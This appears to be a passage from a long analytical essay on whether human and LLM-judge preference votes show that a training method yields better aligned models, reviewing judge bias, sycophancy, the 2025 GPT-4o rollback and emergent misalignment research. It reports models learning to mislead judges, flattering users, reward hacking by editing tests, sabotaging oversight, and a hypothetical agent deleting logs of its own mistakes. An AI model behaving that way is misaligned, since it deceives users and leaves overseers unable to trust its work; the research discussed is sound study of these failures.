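Researchers who have some human votes can also use them to correct an LLM judge. They measure the judge's bias on the pairs that people have judged, then subtract this bias from its verdicts on a much larger set. After this correction, mistakes that favor one model no longer skew the result, so the better prompt is the one whose verdicts correlate more strongly with single human votes. In the DPO matchup, the simple prompt is better, with a correlation of about 0.42 compared with 0.33 for the other prompt.

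The gain in precision is small, because even unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the variance of the estimated win rate only by the square of this correlation, or 17% for the simple prompt. If the votes are independent, combining the volunteers' 272 votes with unlimited GPT-4 verdicts would give about as precise an estimate as 330 human votes. LLM judges look much cheaper than people mainly when researchers assume that the judges have no bias.

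### Style and substance

Feuer and colleagues asked whether models that LLM judges prefer are also measurably better. They assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers, covering 152,380 test items. They used tests of world knowledge, instruction following, and safety as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness, and harmlessness, respectively. These measures are imperfect, since a model can score well on knowledge tests and still be dishonest.

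They then applied DPO to three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already gone through SFT on different datasets. The table shows each score before and after DPO.

| SFT data | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

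After DPO, the LLM judge's scores rose sharply for all three models. Knowledge scores fell by one to two points, which is more than the margin of error, while changes in instruction-following scores were within it. Safety scores rose by five points for the Magpie model and by less than one point for the others. The models' responses may have become more pleasant to read, but the other tests show little general improvement, so someone who saw only the judge's scores would overestimate how much DPO helped. All three models used the same preference dataset, and another dataset might give different results.

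Feuer and colleagues also damaged the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sarcasm affected every sentence and the false claim only one. Still, people who rely on an answer would usually prefer rudeness to an error in an important fact.

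Feuer and colleagues' evidence on rankings is weaker than their paper's summary suggests. They write that LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The human votes on Arena correlated somewhat more strongly with them, at 0.65 and 0.68. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these data can't show whether the LLM judge was worse than people.

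### Newer judges on questions with known answers

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, give much more favourable evidence. They used five benchmarks with known answers, covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, short factual questions and general reasoning. Between 10 and 27 models gave free-form answers to each benchmark's questions. An LLM judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

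*Correct Looks Better* measures how well rankings match using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, 6% to 9% of pairs were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks, a tau of at least 0.82. On the fifth, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, the same judge put 20% of pairs in the wrong order, a tau of 0.60. This doesn't fit the paper's conference slides, which give a tau above 0.79 for all benchmarks. Averaged over the five benchmarks, tau was between 0.80 and 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b, the larger gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning model o3, so a stronger judge made little difference on average.

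The SimpleQA result is still impressive, because gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When the model labeled single answers as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking put 38% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many.

A weak judge can do this because it has clues other than correctness. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these comparisons and still got a tau of 0.68. One clue was what they call echo, where a model repeats itself instead of stopping after its final answer. Less accurate models did this more often.

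Repeated text, or echo, was added to answers in 500 comparisons to test whether it affected the verdicts. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the o3 judge picked the first answer 65% of the time, but only 29% of the time after echo was added to that answer. When exactly one answer was right, echo had no clear effect.

This result supports using LLM judges to rank very different models on questions with definite answers, but it gives less support to using them to compare two fine-tuning methods. The models on Remeli and Hardt's initial list ranged from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to Claude Opus 4, and across such a range tidy writing is a good sign of accuracy. But two methods applied to the same starting model may differ mainly in how they change its writing. The judge gave the DPO models that Feuer and colleagues tested higher scores even as those models lost knowledge. Remeli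 and Hardt acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended tasks or models trained to win comparisons.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to score new models before enough visitors have voted on them. It uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. AutoEval takes real prompts from the site, along with another model's answers, and generates the new model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and a formula converts the difference in scores into a probability that a visitor would prefer the new model's answer. AutoEval counts this probability as a fraction of a vote. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer A on every prompt, an accurate reward model would give A a win rate of 60% instead of 100%.

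Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes. When the true gap between two models was more than 10 points, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. Gaps of this size are hard to detect, because a model with a 10-point lead on Arena's scale wins only 51.4% of votes.

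Arena reports that the reward model predicts individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These judges did worst when neither answer was clearly better. A model trained on the relevant voters' choices therefore seems to predict their votes better than a more capable model given written instructions.

Arena is assessing its own product here, but it rightly tested AutoEval on models that weren't in AutoEval's training data. Accurate predictions for this year's models may not carry over to next year's, because voters' standards and the models' faults both change. Arena therefore keeps retraining the reward model, and it labels scores that come from AutoEval until enough human votes arrive. Accuracy might also fall if developers could train their models against the reward model, since RLHF pushes a model towards whatever its reward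 model overrates.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge may also favour answers it wrote itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from that of people and other models. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, the models that recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more.

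Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a judge model isn't biased for favouring its own answers if they really are better. Most earlier studies used subjective tasks, which have no correct answers to check this against. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in how researchers measure self-preference and estimates that fixing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Some apparent self-preference may come from incompetence. A judge that can't solve a problem may find its own wrong answer convincing, but it might be just as convinced if another model had written it.

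Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses, which suggests that some self-preference is real. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of matchups, the model would choose them in 68%.

Self-preference did not directly threaten the DPO study, because GPT-4 wrote neither set of summaries. It matters more when a language model supplies the training data. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that LLM judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, such as one from the same family. Suppose a researcher trains one model on GPT-4's answers and another on people's answers, then asks GPT-4 to compare them. The first model could win because its answers resemble GPT-4's. Giving both methods the same training data reduces this problem but may not remove it, since one method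 may train a model to imitate that data more closely than the other does.

### What a substitute judge can inherit

A judge that predicts human votes can at best be as valid as those votes. Even a perfect model of the Stanford volunteers' choices couldn't show what other readers would choose, though it could compare DPO and PPO on thousands more posts and nearly eliminate the error from the choice of posts. If the volunteers tended to miss invented details, such as the boyfriend's age in one of the summaries, the model would reproduce those oversights. AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 likewise shows that it reproduces the verdicts of Arena's visitors, including any mistakes they share.

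In practice an LLM judge usually inherits less validity than this, because researchers validate it on one comparison and use it on another. A judge that ranks forty varied models well may still have a small bias towards one of two similar methods, as GPT-4 did with the simple prompt. The most direct check is to collect human votes on a sample of the outputs being compared.

An LLM judge can be more valid than human votes if researchers check it against facts. Remeli and Hardt compared their judges' rankings with answer keys, so their evidence doesn't depend on whether people can recognise a correct answer. In July 2026, Arena applied a similar idea to open-ended conversations. Its system extracts factual claims from two competing answers, and search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims whose truth is already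 known. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and an optional version of the leaderboard combines these results with visitors' votes.

Models' scores for factual accuracy were only weakly related to their scores from human votes, so even a perfect predictor of the votes would have missed most of the information in the accuracy scores. But the fact check ignores opinions and other claims that a web search can't settle, and a model can avoid false claims by saying nothing useful. Arena therefore weights the fact check at 25% by default and human votes at 75%.

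## When judges prefer answers that are wrong

The sixth premise of the argument from votes to alignment is that preferred answers are better. It fails if judges often miss errors, particularly if one method's errors are easier to miss than another's.

### Approval, checking and correctness

A preference benchmark measures only whether judges approve of an answer at first sight. Judges would often still approve of that answer after checking it carefully, and it is often correct and good for the person who asked, but none of this is guaranteed.

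In the DPO study, one summary added that a boyfriend was 30 years old. A judge could easily approve that summary after a quick read, then reject it after checking the post. A judge who knows no pharmacology could reread a wrong answer about a drug for hours without noticing the error. Someone who asks which television to buy may not know whether the advice was good until the television arrives.

Judges' mistakes can put the wrong method ahead when one method's errors are harder to spot, and training on approval can cause exactly this.

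### Why training on approval can hide errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Judges approve all 50 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. If training makes the model give only the kinds of answers that judges approved, in the same proportions, it will be right on 50 out of every 60 answers, or about 83%.

On harder questions, the same model might get only 5 of 100 right. The same judges would approve all 5 right answers, along with 19 of the 95 wrong ones. After training, the model would be right about 21% of the time.

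Training made the model more accurate in both cases. But judges who used to catch 80% of its errors now catch none, because the remaining errors are all kinds they miss. They would approve every answer to the hard questions, although four in five are wrong, and might well prefer this model to a rival that is right 40% of the time but makes obvious mistakes. Real training doesn't remove detectable errors this thoroughly, and the example holds even if the model doesn't have approval as its goal.

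### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human judges on two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

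They took 7-billion-parameter models that had already gone through SFT and trained them further with PPO, using three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- Another reward model for QuALITY had learned from votes on Arena.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

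Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through Upwork, had three minutes for each QuALITY question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know which model had produced each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
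|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO. For those questions, false approvals rose 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward and 18.3 points on APPS. With the first reward, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

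Laziness doesn't explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was clearly laid out, so its error was easy to find. On QuALITY, both models invented evidence for wrong answers, but judges found the trained model's more convincing.

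The two tasks compare the judges' choices with different standards. QuALITY's answer key comes from three to five readers who had no time limit. The judges had three minutes, although the passages average about 5,000 tokens and take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The result on QuALITY therefore compares hurried human judgement with careful human judgement. On APPS, the standard is the official tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

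### The dispute over the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut QuALITY stories to roughly a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward depended on how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

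They then reran the version based on Arena votes, this time using full stories and a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

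The critique is persuasive against the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can only make its answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues' control run supports this, because accuracy rose and false approvals increased far less when they rewarded models for true correctness instead.

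Even if the training was badly flawed, the sixth premise is still doubtful. Judges approved of a model more often although it was hardly more accurate, so a benchmark based on their approval would have shown an improvement. The critique also applies less to the programming result, since only about a third of the problems were cut short. (The 384-token limit on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.) The size of the effect in competent training is still unclear. The models were small even for 2024, and today's models make fewer errors on such tasks, but the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

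### Confident wording

A confident tone can hide errors even when a model hasn't been trained on approval. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for comparison. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in authoritative answers.

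Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Ranking by the crowd's error counts would therefore have put the more accurate set of answers second. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased in checking their own experiment.

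Hosking and colleagues also had one group of crowdworkers score 900 answers for overall quality while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, either because people didn't mind them or didn't notice them.

More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They present this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

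### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

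The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

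By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether side-by-side votes favoured it. But the episode is a good example of the sixth premise failing while the fifth holds. The judges were ChatGPT's own users asking their own questions, so a more representative group would not have solved the problem. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

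### What flattering answers do to people

Controlled experiments since then show that many people prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a language model that either endorsed their actions or did not. People rated the endorsing version's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. On seven-point scales, those who used the endorsing version were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends.

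Only the participants knew what had happened in these conflicts, so some may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this in another experiment, where 804 people imagined themselves in disputes from a Reddit forum whose users had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The flattering answer raised people's belief that they were right by two points. The Reddit votes are also human judgments, but the voters had no stake in the dispute. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

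In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of a model, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Asking which version was most objective might therefore have produced a different winner from the same conversations.

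Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the agreeable model consistently rated their conversations with it as more helpful than people who used the neutral model rated theirs. They spent as much time with other people but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). This difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. A separate experiment with 1,099 people did not support the idea that flattery had turned people against those they were in conflict with, as it found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

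*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a similar pattern in over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users tended to rate conversations favourably even when the model risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions, for example by confirming that someone was spying on them. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand involved severe cases of such distorted beliefs. The ratings come only from users who chose to leave one, and a language model classified which conversations were risky.

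*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit users' accounts, finds that users describe sycophancy as sometimes harmless or even beneficial. If someone who needs comfort picks the more comforting answer, their vote may be a good measure of what they needed.

### Helping judges and measuring their errors

The simplest remedy is to give judges more time. This should work well for reading comprehension, since QuALITY's answer key shows what unhurried readers can do, but it would probably help less with code. The programmers already spent over nine minutes on each program and still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong ones. Access to the official tests would have helped them far more than extra time.

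A critic model could also point out possible errors for the judge to check. Wen and colleagues mention critiques, debates between models and automatically written test cases as possible aids. They didn't try any of these, and they note that researchers have rarely tested such aids on convincing errors. A critic can also be convincingly wrong, so researchers should compare judges' accuracy with and without its help.

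Researchers can also mix in answers already known to be right or wrong to measure how often judges make mistakes. Easy ones test only whether judges are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and judges rated these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. Yet crowdworkers from the same site missed factual errors. They also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected their view of the facts.

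Harder items allow a correction. If judges approve a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and approve a share p of a method's answers overall, then the share that is correct is

(p − f) / (t − f).

Suppose judges approve 70% of method A's answers and 60% of method B's, and t is 90%. If f is 41% for both, A is right 59% of the time and B 39%. But if A was trained on approval and judges accept 65% of its wrong answers, A is right only 20% of the time and B is the better method. (The 41% and 65% are the false-approval rates from Wen and colleagues' first QuALITY set-up, before and after training.)

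Verified items must therefore come from the methods being compared. An old set of wrong answers would probably have given 41% for both methods. The correction is also sensitive to errors in f. An error of ten points could move the estimate for A from 20% to 43%, and even measuring f that precisely takes about 90 wrong answers per method. Researchers who can verify that many answers should probably count how many are correct instead. Verified items are most useful for detecting when judges can't do the task.

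### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes nobody can tell whether advice was good until later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train two shopping assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One learned from preferences a simulated customer gave at the end of each conversation, and the other from preferences the customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out.

Two hundred people then used one of the assistants to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product had the feature. Utility in the table is −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

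| Assistant trained on | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preferences | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Preferences after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings alone would have made the assistants look equally good. Liang and colleagues found that people's first ratings correlated with how well they had actually done for the assistant trained on outcomes, but found no significant correlation for the other assistant. Customers were easy to mislead in this task because they could learn about the hidden features only from the assistant, but a real customer who doesn't check the specifications is in much the same position.

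Asking people for ratings later is different from measuring outcomes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may help with flattery that people get tired of. But the people who used an agreeable model for three weeks still rated it highly at the end, so their satisfaction would not have revealed the effect on the rest of their social lives.

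### Where a first impression is enough

When an answer is meant to produce a reaction in the reader, immediate preference captures nearly all of its quality. If people find one joke funnier or one invitation warmer, they can hardly be wrong about that. The same is true of layout and most questions of style, although an answer people like at first can become tiresome after many readings.

Human preference is weak evidence of quality in research, medical advice and code, where an answer's value depends on facts that a judge can't see on the page. Code is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can run it. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Medical advice is harder to check, because a patient may recover despite bad advice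 or get worse despite good advice. A research report may contain dozens of claims, each of which takes longer to check than the whole report takes to read.

Summaries of Reddit posts are somewhere in between. The Stanford volunteers could have caught nearly every invented detail by rereading the post, but Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how many the volunteers missed. If careful checking had moved a net 22 of the 272 votes from DPO to PPO, the result would have been a tie. That would require DPO's summaries to contain more errors than PPO's, or errors that were harder to spot. There is no particular reason to expect this, but a researcher could check the 150 pairs against the posts in a day or two.

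## What preference results show about general alignment

Even if DPO's summaries were better than PPO's on every task and for every group of judges, it wouldn't follow that DPO produces better aligned models. That conclusion also requires the last of the seven premises, that better answers show a better aligned system. How strong an assumption this is depends on what "aligned" means.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

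In one sense, a model is aligned if it does what its user intends. Ouyang and colleagues used this definition for InstructGPT and included intentions that users rarely state, such as wanting a truthful answer. Intentions differ from literal instructions, as Gabriel (2020) illustrates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* with a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program went round in circles and scored highly without finishing the race.

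*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines "aligned" more broadly, as helpful, honest and harmless. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues explain that such an assistant "will always try" to act in people's interests, inform them accurately and avoid harming them. "Always" includes situations that no test covers, and "try" refers to the assistant's aims rather than its results. Askell and colleagues note that even a perfectly aligned system could fail because it was mistaken or not capable enough. A capable system with bad aims could also write an excellent summary, so a vote for the better summary may reflect skill more than alignment.

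People who worry about losing control of AI mostly want to know whether a system's aims stay acceptable in new situations and when nobody is checking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) contrast an intent-aligned model, which does what its developers intend, with a reward-seeker, which does whatever it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

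### What InstructGPT's researchers could measure

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless, and needed ways to measure these qualities. Their main measure of helpfulness was judges' preferences. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's answer with its belief about the correct answer, but they write that "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". They instead measured truthfulness by counting invented details and using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They acknowledge that these measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

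To assess harmlessness, judges were first asked to mark potentially harmful answers. This required them to speculate about how somebody would use the text, so they were asked to mark narrower faults instead, such as sexual content or insults to protected groups.

These were sensible choices, but InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 leaves out most of the original definition. The measures also sometimes gave conflicting results. Judges preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size. In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic of those compared, but judges liked its answers least, perhaps because many were very short or incoherent.

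### Two models that no vote can separate

The inference from preference to alignment has two steps. The first is to conclude that method A is better at instilling what people want because judges prefer its answers to the tested prompts. The second is to conclude that A's models will therefore also behave better in untested situations.

Two models could give identical answers to every prompt in a preference benchmark and still behave differently elsewhere. If a company let each of them manage its files overnight without supervision, one might do the work as asked while the other deleted the logs that record its mistakes. The benchmark would not reveal this difference, because voters would see the same answer from both models and each would win about half the votes. Collecting more votes would only make it more certain that the win rate is 50%.

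Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis. These votes are equally probable whichever model deletes the logs, so they don't change the odds that it is one model rather than the other.

Real models are seldom this closely matched, but a win rate can also hide a difference that does appear in the test. Suppose two models are equally good except that one loses every comparison on one prompt in a thousand. Its win rate is 49.95%, and a study would need about 10 million independent votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the model gives dangerous medical advice on those prompts, the difference is serious even though it lowers the win rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

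Experiments published since 2025 show that a model can give good answers on tested prompts and still behave badly elsewhere, so the thought experiment has practical relevance.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

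Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the code's effect on general behaviour depended on the requests that came with it. This is close to the thought experiment, because a judge comparing only the code in the two training sets would find no difference.

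Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on good advice did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong answers.

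Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a concern for preference training because subtle errors are the ones judges are most likely to approve. However, the training sets that showed this consisted entirely of wrong advice. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) likewise cites an argument that narrow data are an unrealistic proxy for full training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as varying across test questions, so a short list of questions could miss it.

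Improving a model's answers in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples of harmless answers removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, as far as their questions could detect. Even examples unrelated to alignment could reverse the effect. These results give some support to inferring alignment from preference results.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that remains after such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That rate is low, but the model had never given such answers before its training on insecure code.

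Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training left much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the Python instruction and 22.3% of the time with it. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes. None of the model's answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead.

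A benchmark of ordinary prompts would probably miss both problems. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the bad data, but a developer with millions of mixed examples usually wouldn't know what to look for. The experiments were small and used deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how often ordinary preference data have such effects.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe in action

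In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a more realistic case involving models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might edit the tests meant to check it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, learning to reward hack made the models misaligned more generally, and RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by taking actions.

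This is the most direct evidence against the seventh premise, because the safety training was RLHF and had worked according to the chat tests. The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, so the typical figure was presumably lower. The training prompts also resembled conversations, so part of the problem may be that the training didn't cover agentic tasks.

Results on reward hacking also differ between studies. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes misalignment on other tasks rising at about the time a model starts to hack its rewards. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, though deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

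Other research supports the distinction between chat and action. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on different datasets to use tools. The models all declined by similar amounts on tests of dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Judged by those four standard tests alone, they would have seemed about equally safe.

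One explanation, from *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), is that text can be harmful in itself, as bomb-making instructions are, while an action is often harmful because it goes beyond what the user authorised, which the text alone doesn't reveal. For example, the same command to delete a folder may be routine for one user and disastrous for another.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models in a simulated financial system with fixed rules. It separately records what a model writes, which violations it attempts and which of them take effect. If a model writes that it will respect a spending limit and then exceeds it, an evaluation of its text alone would miss the violation.

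Most preference benchmarks compare final messages, so a vote between two agents' reports of completed work mainly shows which report reads better. People could vote on the agents' behaviour if they saw the full record of actions and knew what the user had authorised.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether training agents to be more helpful would undo their earlier safety training. It used 144 tasks with simulated tools and scored helpfulness and safety separately. After the helpfulness training, 84% of the safety gains remained, more than expected. Optimising for helpfulness therefore need not make a model unsafe, at least when it has already had safety training for similar tasks. A single preference score would not have shown this, because it would have combined helpfulness and safety.

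### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's o3 training

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to distinguish reward-seekers from intent-aligned models. They fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences, and neither set shows a model acting on them. If the copy trained on the first set is more willing to finish tasks at any cost than the other copy, the model is sensitive to what it expects the grader to reward.

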